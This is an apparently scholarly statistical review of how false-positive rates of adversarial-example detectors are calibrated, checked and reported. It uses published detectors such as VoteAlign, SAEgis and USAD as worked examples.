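If the calibration set is too small, no rank satisfies the rule. The highest calibration score lies below q with probability (1 − α)ⁿ, and keeping that probability to at most δ requires n to be at least ln δ / ln(1 − α). For δ = 0.05, the minimum is 59 images at α = 0.05, 299 at α = 0.01 and 2,995 at α = 0.001. SAEgis's target of 2% would require 149 images. It uses 100, so even a threshold at the highest calibration score would have a 13% chance of an FPR above 2%.

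Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, had already proved an equivalent bound for conformal prediction, and notes that it follows from classical results on tolerance regions. He also gives a simpler formula, which sets the conformal level to the desired limit minus √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For 1,000 images and a limit of 5%, the level is only 1.1%, at which detector A catches 39% of attacks. The simpler formula is useful for rough planning, but a computer can evaluate the exact sum almost instantly. Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, use a finite validation set to obtain similar guarantees on the false-alarm rate when detecting inputs from outside the training distribution.

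The Neyman–Pearson rule assumes that the operator fixes α before looking at the scores. An operator who tries several thresholds and picks the most attractive one needs a bound that covers all of them at once, which Bates and colleagues provide. They convert each conformal p-value into a larger one. With 1,000 calibration examples and δ = 0.1, a p-value of about 0.025 becomes about 0.038. With probability at least 90%, the bound then holds for whichever threshold the operator picks, even after seeing the scores.

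### The false-positive rates that both papers measured

VoteAlign protects CLIP, a model that recognises images by comparing them with class names written as text. Three small networks score CLIP's internal features, and the detector averages their scores after putting them on a common scale. It flags an image only if the average passes the threshold and a separate linear classifier also classifies the image as adversarial. Wan and Yang apply the Neyman–Pearson rule to the average score alone. The rule's limit on the false-positive rate also holds for the full detector, because the linear classifier can only remove flags.

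They used 50,000 clean ImageNet images for calibration, with α = 0.001 and δ = 0.05. The formula gives rank 49,962, which leaves 38 scores above the threshold and predicts an average FPR of 0.078%. They calibrated seven comparison detectors in the same way, then ran them and VoteAlign on 100,000 other clean images. The seven flagged between 0.053% and 0.099% of the images, with an average of 0.083%, close to the prediction. VoteAlign flagged 27 images, or 0.027%.

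VoteAlign's false-positive rate (FPR) is lower mainly because of its linear classifier. In ten repeated fits, adding that classifier to the average score removed 62% of the false alarms and raised missed attacks from 1.6 to 1.8 out of 3,066 per fit. In the main comparison, VoteAlign caught 99.97% of successful attacks by a 40-step version of PGD, while the best of the other detectors caught 95.56% with 89 false alarms. VoteAlign had both a higher detection rate and a lower FPR, so this comparison doesn't depend on matching the FPRs.

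Wan and Yang also recalibrated fixed models on smaller random subsets of the clean images. With 3,000 images, the FPR on the test set ranged from 0.007% to 0.036%, and with 20,000 it ranged from 0.024% to 0.031%. The large spread at 3,000 is expected because that is barely above the minimum of 2,995, so the threshold has to be the single highest score. The mean FPR rose from 0.021% to 0.026% with the larger subsets because the rule allows a less strict threshold when there is more data.

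The SAEgis paper reports precision and recall (the detection rate) but not FPR, which has to be calculated from them. Each test set has 100 clean and 100 adversarial images. On medical images attacked with the M-Attack method, the version of SAEgis that combines three layers of the model had a recall of 91% and a precision of 94.7%. It therefore raised 91/0.947, or about 96, alarms, of which five were false, giving an FPR of about 5%.

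When the calibration and test images came from the same collection, each test gave between zero and five false alarms per 100 clean images. The average was 1.7 for the single-layer version and 2.2 for the three-layer version. These figures are consistent with the 2% target, but also with the quantile rule's true average of 2.97%. With 100 calibration images and another 100 test images, the rule gives five or more false alarms about 22% of the time. When the test images came from a different collection, the single-layer version flagged as many as 41 of 100 clean images.

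### Scores that tie

The Beta distribution applies only if no two scores are equal. Scores often tie when they are counts or rounded probabilities, and the false-positive rate then depends on whether the detector flags inputs that score exactly at the threshold.

Suppose the score counts suspicious features. Of 1,000 clean calibration images, 920 have four or fewer, 50 have five and 30 have six or more. The 95% quantile is 5. Flagging scores above 5 gives an FPR of 3% on these images, and flagging scores of 5 or more gives 8%, so no threshold gives 5%. Flagging every score above 5 and a random 40% of the images that score exactly 5 would give 5%, but the randomness makes verdicts less reproducible, as it does in a permutation test.

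When scores tie, flagging only those strictly above the threshold keeps the limit valid under both the conformal rule and the Neyman–Pearson rule, but the FPR can be well below the target. Ties also turn the exact Beta distribution into a one-sided bound, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* explains. SAEgis and VoteAlign both use the strict comparison. SAEgis averages over many image patches, so it has fewer ties than a raw count would.

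Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, ran into severe ties when they used language models to detect phishing and spam emails. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4 for the probability that an email was phishing, it gave only 11 different values across the whole collection. GPT-4o gave ten. They compared a threshold tuned on validation data with a conformal threshold from 2,000 legitimate emails, both for a target FPR of 1%:

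| Scores | Tuned threshold: detection rate / FPR | Conformal threshold: detection rate / FPR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 11 values | 93.8% / 4.0% | 87.5% / 0.8% |
| GPT-4o, 10 values | 88.7% / 1.5% | 56.4% / 0.1% |
| GPT-4o, average of three randomised runs, 105 values | 88.2% / 1.9% | 73.2% / 0.5% |

GPT-4o's scores took only ten distinct values, so many inputs tied and the conformal rule gave a much stricter threshold than the target false-positive rate required. Averaging the scores over three runs broke many of the ties and recovered much of the lost detection rate.

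Bista and colleagues attribute the tuned threshold's overshoot to the coarse scores, but ties alone don't explain Claude's 4.0% FPR. The validation data had 1,705 legitimate emails, far too many for a true FPR of 4% to look like 1% by chance. The tuned rule most likely also flagged emails that scored exactly at the threshold, though the validation and test emails may also have differed.

### A separate threshold for each class

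An overall FPR of 5% can hide large differences between categories. If cat and dog pictures are equally common, a detector that flags 1% of clean cat pictures and 9% of clean dog pictures has an overall FPR of 5%, but it flags clean dog pictures nine times as often as clean cat pictures. Vovk addresses this by computing the p-value using only calibration examples from the same category as the new input. The FPR is then at most α within each category, on average over calibration sets.

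An adversarial example detector has no access to an image's true class, so if its threshold varies by category, the category has to be something it can compute, such as the class that the model predicts. The detector then compares an attacked image with clean images that the model assigns to the same wrong class. This could help an attacker who can choose which wrong class the model predicts, because some classes will have higher thresholds than others.

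Setting a separate threshold for each class takes much more data. If 1,000 calibration images divide evenly among ten classes, each class has 100, and the standard deviation of its FPR is 2.1 points instead of 0.69. The overall FPR is about as stable as before, because the errors of the ten classes partly cancel. The Neyman–Pearson rule at an FPR of 5% requires at least 59 images in every class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so it would require 59,000 images, or 299,000 at an FPR of 1%.

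The 95% confidence also applies to each class separately. With ten classes, the chance that at least one exceeds its limit can be as high as 40%. Setting δ to 0.005 for each class lowers that chance to at most 5%, but raises the minimum to 104 images per class.

### Tuning the detector on the calibration set

The score has to be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration set. If a detector trains on the calibration images, it may learn to give them low scores, and the threshold will then be too low for new images.

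Choosing among finished detectors can have a similar effect. Suppose ten detectors are equally good, have unrelated scores and get their thresholds from the same 1,000 clean images. Their FPRs average 5% but differ by chance, and those with higher FPRs catch more attacks. Someone who picks the detector that catches the most attacks will therefore tend to pick the one with the highest FPR. The highest of the ten FPRs averages about 6.1%, or almost 9% with only 100 calibration images. Real detectors often have related scores, which would make the effect smaller.

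*Full-conformal novelty detection* (2025) constructs an example in which choosing a model by its conformal p-values creates this kind of selection bias. Its error rate is the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false, but the cause is the same.

Calibration should come last and use clean examples that played no part in training or selection. Bista and colleagues recommend a fresh calibration set after every update to the scorer. Wan and Yang freeze their networks, the scaling of the scores and the linear classifier before calibration, but they note that the same images appear in earlier reports. If results on those images influenced the design of their detector, VoteAlign, the calibration set was not strictly independent of it, although with 50,000 images the effect is probably small.

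### Combining p-values from many inputs

Fisher's method is a common way to turn a per-input detector into a batch test by combining its p-values. It adds up their logarithms and rejects if the total is extreme. The method assumes that the p-values are independent, but conformal p-values that share a calibration set are not, because if the calibration scores happen to be low, every new input looks more suspicious.

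For a large batch of m inputs and a large calibration set of n, Bates and colleagues show that the false-alarm rate of Fisher's method approaches

$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{z_\alpha}{\sqrt{1 + m/n}}\right)$$

For a batch of 50 inputs and 1,000 calibration examples, the average false-positive rate is about 5.4% at a nominal 5%, a difference that hardly matters. When the batch has three times as many inputs as there are calibration examples, the average rises to 20.5%, and the rate is above 70% for the worst tenth of calibration sets. A corrected cut-off restores the average to 5%. For small batches, a permutation test on the detector's scores, with the calibration examples as the reference set, avoids the approximation.

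## Checking the false-positive rate on clean data not used for calibration

A calibrated threshold gives the intended FPR only if clean inputs are exchangeable with the calibration or reference examples and the program works as intended. Running the finished detector on fresh clean examples and counting the alarms tests both conditions at once. It also measures the FPR of the operator's specific threshold, which can be above or below the target because the threshold depends on the calibration set.

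### Counting alarms and putting limits on the rate

1. Freeze the detector and its threshold. For a batch test, freeze the whole procedure that computes the threshold.
2. Run it on N clean trials from the check set. A trial is one input for a per-input detector and one query batch for a batch test.
3. Report the number of alarms, x, together with N and a confidence interval.

The usual choice is the exact binomial interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Its lower limit $p_L$ and upper limit $p_U$ are the rates at which the observed count would be only just believable:

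$$\sum_{i=x}^{N}\binom{N}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{N-i} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{x}\binom{N}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{N-i} = 0.025$$

The lower limit $p_L$ is the FPR at which a count of x or more has a probability of 2.5%, and the upper limit $p_U$ is the FPR at which a count of x or fewer has that probability. When x is 0, the lower limit is 0. If the trials are independent, the interval contains the true FPR at least 95% of the time, whatever that FPR is.

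The test in the opening example flagged 62 of 1,000 clean batches, which gives an interval of 4.8% to 7.9%. The measured 6.2% is therefore compatible with a true FPR of 5%.

Only the upper confidence limit matters for a claim such as "at most 1%", so the whole 5% error probability can go on that side. Wan and Yang do this for VoteAlign, which raised 27 alarms on 100,000 clean images. The one-sided 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is 0.0372%, below their 0.1% target.

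If the check fails and someone adjusts the threshold until it passes, the check set has become a calibration set, and checking the new threshold requires new clean data.

### How many clean trials a check needs

At an FPR of 5%, the rate measured over 1,000 independent trials has a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95/1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. Using ten times as many trials reduces this error by a factor of about three.

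| Clean trials | Alarms | 95% interval for the FPR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 5 | 1.6% to 11.3% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.7% to 6.5% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 4.6% to 5.4% |

A check with 1,000 trials is good at catching large errors. If the true FPR were 8%, the interval would exclude 5% about 96% of the time, compared with only about 27% of the time if the true FPR were 6%.

A strict FPR limit is simplest to check when the detector raises no alarms on the clean data. A detector with an FPR of exactly 1% has probability 0.99ᴺ of raising no alarms in N clean trials, which first drops below 5% at N = 299. So about 300 clean trials without an alarm support an FPR of at most 1% with 95% confidence. More generally, the 95% upper limit after N trials without an alarm is roughly 3/N.

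Planning for zero alarms is risky, though. A detector with a true FPR of 0.5%, half the limit, would get through 299 trials without an alarm only 22% of the time. Larger checks can tolerate a few alarms:

| Alarms allowed | Clean trials needed for "at most 1%" |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 5 | 1,049 |

Giving that same detector about an 80% chance of passing takes around 1,950 trials, of which 12 may raise an alarm.

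Batch tests use up clean data much faster. Three hundred separate batches of 50 need 15,000 clean queries, not counting reference images, but the whole CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000 images.

### The clean check of USAD and its rivals

Zhou and colleagues measure FPRs on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by splitting the images into two halves, one for references and one for queries, so that no image serves as both. Shared images would make the two groups look more alike than separate samples would, hiding false alarms.

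On CIFAR-10, the clean rejection rate of each of the seven tests comes from 1,000 runs at a nominal 5% level. The intervals below treat those runs as independent, but the runs all draw from the same 10,000 images, so the intervals are somewhat too narrow.

| Test | Clean batches flagged | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMD-FUSE | 3.0% | 2.0% to 4.3% |
| USAD | 3.8% | 2.7% to 5.2% |
| SAMMD | 4.0% | 2.9% to 5.4% |
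| MMD-DUAL | 4.0% | 2.9% to 5.4% |
| MMDAgg | 5.0% | 3.7% to 6.5% |
| PCD | 5.6% | 4.3% to 7.2% |
| VD | 6.0% | 4.6% to 7.7% |

Six of the seven intervals contain 5%. MMD-FUSE seems to reject slightly too rarely, but one mild outlier among seven tests isn't very surprising. None of the tests shows clear signs of an inflated FPR. Both halves come from one collection, so the null hypothesis is true by construction. This check can therefore expose a programming error, but it can't show how the tests perform on clean images from elsewhere.

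An experiment on rare attacks in the same paper accidentally provides a second check. Zhou and colleagues used batches of 50 images that were meant to be 1% adversarial, which rounds down to zero adversarial images. USAD flagged 4.4% of these clean batches and SAMMD flagged 1.1%.

SAMMD's false-positive rate of 1.1% is probably compatible with 5%, because it seems to come from only 90 tests. The description of the experiment gives 500 tests per figure, but 500 tests can only produce multiples of 0.2%, and 1.1% isn't one. Every SAMMD rate in that experiment is a multiple of 1/90, so the figure is probably one alarm in 90 tests, which gives an interval from 0.03% to 6.0%. Five or six alarms in 500 tests would have put the whole interval below 3%, so reporting the count alongside the rate would have removed the uncertainty.

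### No false alarms on video

Zhou and colleagues also tried their method on UCF101, a collection of short videos of human actions. They attacked 65 videos from two classes, "applying eye makeup" and "archery", and took 40-frame clips from the clean and attacked versions. A permutation test on the frames detected 81.5% of the attacked videos, which matches 53 of 65. On pairs of clean clips, its FPR was 0.0%.

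The paper doesn't give the number of clean pairs. If there were 65 independent pairs, one per video, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the FPR would be 1 − 0.05^(1/65), or about 4.5%, which only just supports an FPR below 5%. With 50 pairs, the limit would be 5.8%.

Nor does it explain how the pairs were formed, which matters even more. Successive frames resemble each other, so the result of a frame-level permutation test depends heavily on which frames go into which group. Suppose a clean video has 80 frames, neighbouring frames have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further step. A two-sided test that compares averages at a nominal 5% would then have roughly these FPRs:

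| How the 80 frames form two groups of 40 | FPR |
| --- | --- |
| At random | 5% |
| Alternate frames | practically 0% |
| First 40 against last 40 | about 65% |

Two clips from different videos would usually be worse still, because the people and the rooms differ.

A random split would produce no alarms in 65 trials only 3.6% of the time, so an FPR of 0.0% doesn't look like the result of comparing unrelated clips. The most likely explanation is that the two clips in each pair were more alike than a random split would make them, for example because they overlapped or came from nearly the same moments. If so, the result is weak evidence of how a deployed system would perform, since that system has to compare an incoming video with reference videos of other scenes. A more useful check would shuffle whole videos and count trials by video.

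### Clean data from a different source

The clean inputs that a detector meets in use often differ from those that set its threshold. Wan and Yang measured the effect by setting thresholds on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, with a target FPR of 0.5%, and then running the detectors on 2,000 clean images from each of three other collections. They repeated the test with thresholds set on 3,000 images from the new collection. The results for EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, varied the most:

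| Detector (detection rate / FPR) | Threshold set on ImageNet | Threshold set on EuroSAT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GeoLID | 84.2% / 56.95% | 28.7% / 0.20% |
| Defend-CLIP | 8.9% / 0.00% | 52.5% / 0.45% |
| TTP | 99.0% / 0.05% | 99.0% / 0.05% |
| VoteAlign | 100% / 0.00% | 100% / 0.00% |

GeoLID, which combines estimates of local intrinsic dimensionality from several layers, flagged more than half of the clean satellite images in EuroSAT, compared with 2.0% of clean food photographs and 0.9% of clean texture images. Its 84% detection rate on EuroSAT came from flagging most images, whether or not they had been attacked. New thresholds corrected the FPR on EuroSAT, but GeoLID could then barely detect the attacks.

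Defend-CLIP, which measures how an image's features drift as noise is added, had the opposite problem. Clean satellite images scored lower than ImageNet photographs, so the old threshold was too high and the detector missed most attacks. An operator is less likely to notice this problem, because a low false-alarm rate doesn't prompt complaints.

VoteAlign's 0.00% means no alarms in 2,000 images, which is compatible with a true FPR of up to 0.15%. Wan and Yang point out that such zeros describe only the finite test sets used.

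Much smaller shifts matter too. CIFAR-10.1 is a set of about 2,000 images that researchers collected later to imitate CIFAR-10 as closely as they could. Zhou and colleagues used it as a harmless shift, drawing 30 reference sets of 100 images and testing 100 query batches of 50 images against each set. For comparison, they ran the same tests on CIFAR-10 images attacked with PGD at a budget of 4/255.

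| | PCD | VD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FPR on CIFAR-10.1 at a nominal 5% | 7.77% | 9.75% |
| Detection rate at a nominal 5% | 100% | 100% |
| AUROC, attacked against CIFAR-10.1 batches | 0.9996 | 1.0000 |
| Detection rate with the threshold reset to 5% FPR on CIFAR-10.1 | 99.93% | 100% |
| Reset to 3% | 99.90% | 100% |
| Reset to 1% | 99.57% | 99.93% |

The shift raised the FPR of VD to nearly twice the nominal level. But the attacked batches scored so much higher that a stricter threshold could remove most of the false alarms with almost no loss in detection. The table covers only the two components, not USAD itself.

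The results with reset thresholds are promising but probably overstate how well the method works. The tests used batches made up entirely of adversarial images, from an attack that both statistics already caught every time. When only 20% of the images in a batch were adversarial, VD's detection rate was 78% even at its ordinary threshold, and a stricter threshold would lower that rate.

The 1% FPR also holds by construction, because the threshold was set on the same CIFAR-10.1 batches used to measure it. A fixed threshold on the batch statistic works like a per-input detector's threshold, except that each calibration example is a whole batch. Two thousand images make only 40 separate batches of 50, so the conformal rule can't guarantee an FPR below 1/41, or about 2.4%. Guaranteeing 1% would require at least 99 separate batches to set the threshold, and more to check it.

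### A detector trained on simulated physics

Particle physicists routinely face a version of this problem because they train on simulated collisions and then analyse real ones. In *Shapes are not enough*, Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026) built an attack that alters simulated events so that a classifier gets them wrong, but barely changes the distribution of each feature or the correlations between features. They then trained a network, without using any real events, to tell clean simulated events from attacked ones.

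They ran this detector on real collisions recorded by the CMS experiment at CERN in 2012. Nobody had tampered with those events, so every event it flagged was a false positive. Even when an event needed a score above 0.8 to count as clean, an average of about 80% of the real events passed, nearly the same as for simulated events. Across ten training runs, the results varied more for real events than for simulated ones.

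Bechtle and colleagues conclude that the detector shows no substantial gap between real and simulated events. That seems fair at this operating point, where the FPR is about 20%. At 1%, the threshold would depend on the few most unusual clean events, and real and simulated events could differ there even if they agree on average.

They also tested whether the ten detectors tended to flag the same clean events. If every event had the same chance p of a false alarm in each run, independently of the other runs, its number of false alarms across the ten runs would follow a binomial distribution. Significantly more events had false alarms in two, three or four runs than this distribution predicts.

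Some excess is unsurprising, since the events probably aren't all equally easy to recognise as clean. But it affects how to count trials. Suppose the average FPR is 5%. If all events were equally difficult, about 1.2% of them would get three or more false alarms in ten runs. If a fifth of the events had a 25% chance of a false alarm in each run and the rest had none, 9.5% of all events would get three or more. Retraining a detector ten times and running it on the same 1,000 clean examples therefore doesn't give 10,000 independent trials, and an interval computed as if it did would be too narrow.

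### Testing for closeness instead of equality

With enough data, an ordinary batch test will reject almost any real clean traffic, because clean traffic never matches an old reference set perfectly. Zhou and colleagues suggest testing for closeness instead. If D measures the distance between the clean distribution P and the query distribution Q, the null hypothesis changes from P = Q to

$$D(P, Q) \le \delta$$

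where δ is the largest harmless difference that the operator is willing to tolerate. They leave a formal procedure for VD and PCD to future work.

A test on averages shows what this costs. Suppose each input has one score with a standard deviation of 1, the reference average is known almost exactly, and the operator tolerates a shift of up to δ = 0.2. Both tests below have a nominal level of 5% and use batches of 50:

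| True shift in the average | Equality test raises an alarm | Closeness test raises an alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 0.2 (harmless) | 29% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 56% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 68% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |

The closeness test keeps false alarms on the harmless shift at 5% and still detects large attacks. It more often misses attacks that move the score only a little further than ordinary traffic does, but more data helps. In batches of 500, it would detect a shift of 0.3 about 72% of the time, while the equality test would flag the harmless shift 99% of the time.

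More data can't help detect an attack that stays within the tolerance δ. An attacker who knows δ can keep the shift just below it, and the attack will pass the test. One easy way to do this is to mix clean inputs in with the adversarial ones. The CIFAR-10.1 results are encouraging because the attacked batches were far from the harmless ones, but an attack designed to keep the statistic low would narrow that gap.

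Closeness testing also lacks the simple proof that justifies permutation tests. Shuffling the labels shows how large the statistic gets when P and Q are equal, but a closeness test requires knowing how large it gets when they are δ apart. The operator therefore needs a different calculation, often an approximate one, or many examples of harmless shifts. Choosing δ also requires many such examples, because one shifted dataset shows only how far one kind of clean data can drift, and later traffic may drift further or in another direction.

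### One reference set for many batches

Even without any shift, false alarms become correlated when many query batches share a reference set. If the reference images happen to be slightly unusual, every clean batch looks a little too different from them. For a test that compares averages, with n reference examples and batches of m, the differences for two separate batches have a correlation of

$$\frac{m}{n+m}$$

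With 100 reference images and batches of 50, that is one third. With 1,000 reference images, it is less than 0.05. As in the earlier permutation example, the FPR for one reference set depends on how far its average lies from the true average:

| Error of the reference average | FPR with 100 reference images | FPR with 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| One standard error | 4.6% | 5.0% |
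| Two standard errors | 16% | 6.6% |

An operator who tests 200 clean batches a day against the same 100 reference images might get about three false alarms a day or about 32, depending on those images, and that rate would continue until someone replaced them.

This also affects the precision of the CIFAR-10.1 results. Thirty reference sets with 100 batches each make 3,000 tests. If the tests were independent, the standard error at a 5% FPR would be 0.4 points. Under the model above, however, two false-alarm indicators that share a reference set have a correlation of about 0.06. With 100 batches per reference set, this correlation raises the standard error to about 1.1 points, the same as for 420 independent tests.

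VD fits this model well because it compares a single number between the two groups. Its rate of 9.75% is still more than four standard errors above 5%, so the increase is almost certainly real. If the same standard error applies to PCD, its rate of 7.77% is about two and a half standard errors above 5%, which is fairly strong evidence of an increase, but weaker than one would expect from 3,000 tests.

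Someone who will deploy one fixed reference set should check that set with many fresh clean batches. With the set fixed, the batches are independent, so the binomial interval is correct for the FPR this operator will have. To evaluate a method in general, each trial should use a newly drawn reference set, because otherwise the result may mostly reflect one lucky or unlucky set.

### False alarms over time

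The longer a detector runs, the more likely it is to raise at least one false alarm. At an FPR of 5%, the first false alarm comes on the 20th independent clean batch on average, and the chance of at least one in 20 batches is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Over 100 batches, the chance is 99.4%.

When batches of 50 images share a reference set of 100, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 batches falls to about 52%. The expected number is still one, so when false alarms do occur, they tend to occur in groups.

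Sliding windows, which Zhou and colleagues suggest as an option, produce more false alarms and make them more correlated. If each window of 50 queries shares half of them with the next, the number of tests doubles, and so does the expected number of false alarms. For a two-sided test of averages with a large reference set, a false alarm in one window raises the chance of another in the next from 5% to about 18%.

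If the window moves by one query at a time, that chance rises to about 81%. Over 10,000 clean queries, the roughly 500 false alarms would form about 93 unbroken runs. Treating each run as one incident greatly reduces the count, but it is still about nine times the ten alarms expected from separate windows.

An operator can limit the chance of any false alarm in a day by dividing the allowed chance by the number of tests that day and using the result as the false-positive rate for each test. This works however strongly the tests depend on each other, but it is stricter than necessary for sliding windows because neighbouring tests are nearly the same. A less strict approach is to run the detector over whole days of clean traffic, record the highest value of the statistic each day, and set one threshold for that daily maximum.

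Each day then counts as one trial. Supporting the claim that false alarms occur on at most 5% of days requires 59 independent clean days without an alarm, or 93 if one day has an alarm. None of these days can be ones used to set the threshold, and the operator has to be confident that nobody attacked the system on any of them.

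## What repeated splits of the same data do and do not show

Papers usually report a detection rate as an average over many batches or splits drawn at random from one dataset, followed by a "±". Drawing more of them is easy and makes the ± smaller. But the ± only shows how precisely the researchers measured the detection rate on that dataset. New images, a new attack run or a newly trained classifier could change the rate by much more than the ±.

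### What a "±" covers

| Source of variation | What differs | Does a ± over repeated batches cover it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resampling seed | The random shuffles and noise inside each test | Yes |
| Subsample | Which images from the pool end up in a batch | Yes |
| Calibration or reference set | The clean images behind the threshold | Only if each repetition draws a new set |
| Image pool | The images that the researchers collected and attacked | No |
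| Trained model | The weights of the classifier or detector | Only if each repetition retrains it |
| Attack run | The attack's random starting points | Only if each repetition reruns the attack |

Whether variation from retraining matters depends on the claim. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, distinguish between evaluating one trained model and evaluating the method that trains it. A paper claiming that one detection method is better than another should account for retraining, but an operator deploying one particular detector doesn't need to know how much retraining would change it.

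### Drawing more batches from the same images

Let σ² be the variance of the result from a single random draw, and let τ be the covariance between two draws from the same dataset. The average of K draws then has variance

$$\tau + \frac{\sigma^2 - \tau}{K}$$

Only the second term shrinks as K grows. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) calls this term split noise and the first term sampling variance. Sampling variance comes from having one finite dataset, so repeating the splits does not reduce it.

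USAD's experiments show how much repeated draws can overlap. Zhou and colleagues use ten random seeds with 100 draws each, so most of their detection rates are averages over 1,000 batches. On ImageNet, all the adversarial batches of 50 come from the same 500 attacked images. Each image appears in about 100 of the 1,000 batches, and any two batches share five images on average. The pool may be smaller for weak attacks, because Zhou and colleagues keep only adversarial examples that fool the classifier.

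To get a rough idea of the effect, consider a test that compares averages and detects 50% of adversarial batches. Each batch of 50 gets its own new reference set of 50 clean images. The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

| Batches drawn | From 500 attacked images | From 10,000 attacked images | If every batch were independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10.2 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 9.1 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
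| 10,000 | 8.9 | 2.1 | 0.5 |

One thousand batches drawn from 500 images are only about as informative as 30 independent ones, and drawing 9,000 more makes almost no difference. With 10,000 images, as on CIFAR-10, the limited pool adds less uncertainty, but still more than drawing only 1,000 batches does. For other tests, the limit for 500 images would range from almost zero to about 16 points, depending on how strongly individual images affect the verdict.

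### What USAD's "±" seems to be

Zhou and colleagues call their ± values standard deviations. At a detection rate of 50%, the rates from individual seeds, with 100 batches each, should have a standard deviation of about 5 points, while the standard error of the average over all 1,000 batches should be 1.6 points. In their CIFAR-10 results for different perturbation budgets, the ± values for rates near 50% are between 1.0 and 1.9 points, so they are almost certainly standard errors of the average. They measure only the noise from drawing batches and don't show how the rates would vary on other images.

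The ImageNet values are larger, with the ± averaging 2.7 points across the 12 ResNet-50 rates between 40% and 60%. Drawing batches can't by itself explain a ± that large, so something probably changed from seed to seed but stayed the same within each seed. If each seed had attacked its own 500 images, the model above would give a ± of about 3.2 points. The ± would then be more useful because it would cover part of the variation between pools, but the paper describes only one selection of 500 images.

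A few ± values are larger still. On WideResNet-28, another classifier, the VD component detected 48.4% ± 10.5% of batches from the Carlini–Wagner attack. One possible cause is that all 100 batches for each seed shared a reference set. With a shared set of 50 images, the model gives a spread of about ±9 points.

Gao and colleagues repeated the training as well as the testing. They trained SAMMD's kernel on 500 images of each kind, tested it on 100 random subsets of the remaining images, and did all of this 20 times. The spread across the 20 rounds therefore includes variation from training the kernel and choosing the training images, but not from the classifier or the attack, which stayed the same.

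The reported ± values are also hard to interpret. SAMMD's false-positive rate on SVHN is given as 5.3% ± 1.7 points. Counting noise alone would produce a standard deviation of 2.2 points between rounds and a standard error of 0.5 points for the average. The 1.7 could be a standard deviation, or a standard error that kernel training made larger. A sentence stating what the ± measures and what changed between repetitions would settle which it is.

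### Different results for the same detector

Zhou and colleagues tested whether USAD's way of combining VD and PCD is better than adding them with equal weights. Against PGD at a budget of 1/255, USAD detected 79.7% of batches and the equal-weight sum detected 75.2%, a gain of 4.5 points. If the two methods ran on separate batches, this gain has a standard error of 1.9 points and is statistically significant at the 5% level.

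However, USAD's detection rate was 76.9% in the paper's next experiment, under the same stated conditions. That is 2.8 points lower, a drop of more than half the claimed gain. The equal-weight sum might also have scored lower in the second experiment, so this doesn't disprove the gain. But one comparison on one pool is weak evidence for a difference of this size. At 2/255 the gain was 2.4 points, with a standard error of 1.9, and at 3/255 both methods detected everything.

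Other results in the paper differ by much more. All the rates below are for PGD on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and batches of 50:

| Detector and budget | One experiment | Another experiment | Difference (points) | Standard error from drawing batches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| USAD, 1/255 | 79.7% | 76.9% | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| USAD, 1/255 | 79.7% | 66.3% | 13.4 | 2.0 |
| USAD, 2/255 | 77.9% | 92.5% | 14.6 | 1.6 |
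| SAMMD, 4/255 | 83.2% | 56.2% | 27.0 | 2.0 |

Luck in drawing batches can explain the first difference but not the other three. The ablation used 100 reference images. If the other experiment used fewer, that could explain why USAD did better in the ablation at 1/255, but not why it did worse at 2/255. Other possible causes are a new attack run, different kernel settings or a different copy of the classifier. Whatever the cause, it stayed fixed within each experiment, so more draws would not have revealed it. The ± values for the two SAMMD rates are only 0.9 and 1.9 points.

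### Checking the number of repetitions

A rate from N tests must be a whole number divided by N. Readers can check a stated N by multiplying the reported rates by it and seeing whether the results are whole numbers, allowing for rounding. When rates are reported to three decimals, this check works only for N well below 1,000, because a larger N fits almost any rate.

In Zhou and colleagues' experiment with rare attacks, SAMMD's rates fit 90 tests instead of the stated 500, as noted earlier. The rates for MMD-DUAL, one of the rival tests that combine several kernels, follow the same pattern:

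| Reported rate | Times 500 | Times 90 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.189 | 94.5 | 17.0 |
| 0.311 | 155.5 | 28.0 |
| 0.511 | 255.5 | 46.0 |
| 0.033 | 16.5 | 3.0 |

All 40 rates for SAMMD and MMD-DUAL are multiples of 1/90, rounded to three decimals. Only about 9% of three-decimal numbers fit this pattern, so this can't be a coincidence. The rates for MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE do fit 500 tests. USAD's rates fit 180 tests, except for four of the five rates at 5% adversarial content.

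There are several innocent explanations. Zhou and colleagues may have run fewer tests for some methods to save time, some runs may have failed, or some numbers may come from an earlier version of the experiment. USAD's main advantage is also far too large for the number of tests to matter. In batches of 50 with 10% adversarial images, USAD detected 65.0% and MMD-DUAL 18.9%. Smaller differences are less reliable. At 2% adversarial content, MMD-DUAL's rate varies between 1.1% and 10.0% across batch sizes, and with 90 tests much of that variation is probably noise.

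The paper's three main CIFAR-10 tables list 1,000 repetitions, but every rate in them is a multiple of 0.002, as it would be with 500 tests. With 1,000 tests, about half of the more than 60 rates below 100% should have an odd third decimal, and none does. The ± values also fit 500 tests, since they average 2.2 points for rates near 50%, which is the standard error for that number of tests.

If so, the intervals given earlier for the seven tests' clean rejection rates are too narrow. The interval for VD's 6.0% would be about 4.1% to 8.5%, instead of 4.6% to 7.7%. The interval for MMD-FUSE's 3.0% would be about 1.7% to 4.9%, which still just excludes 5%.

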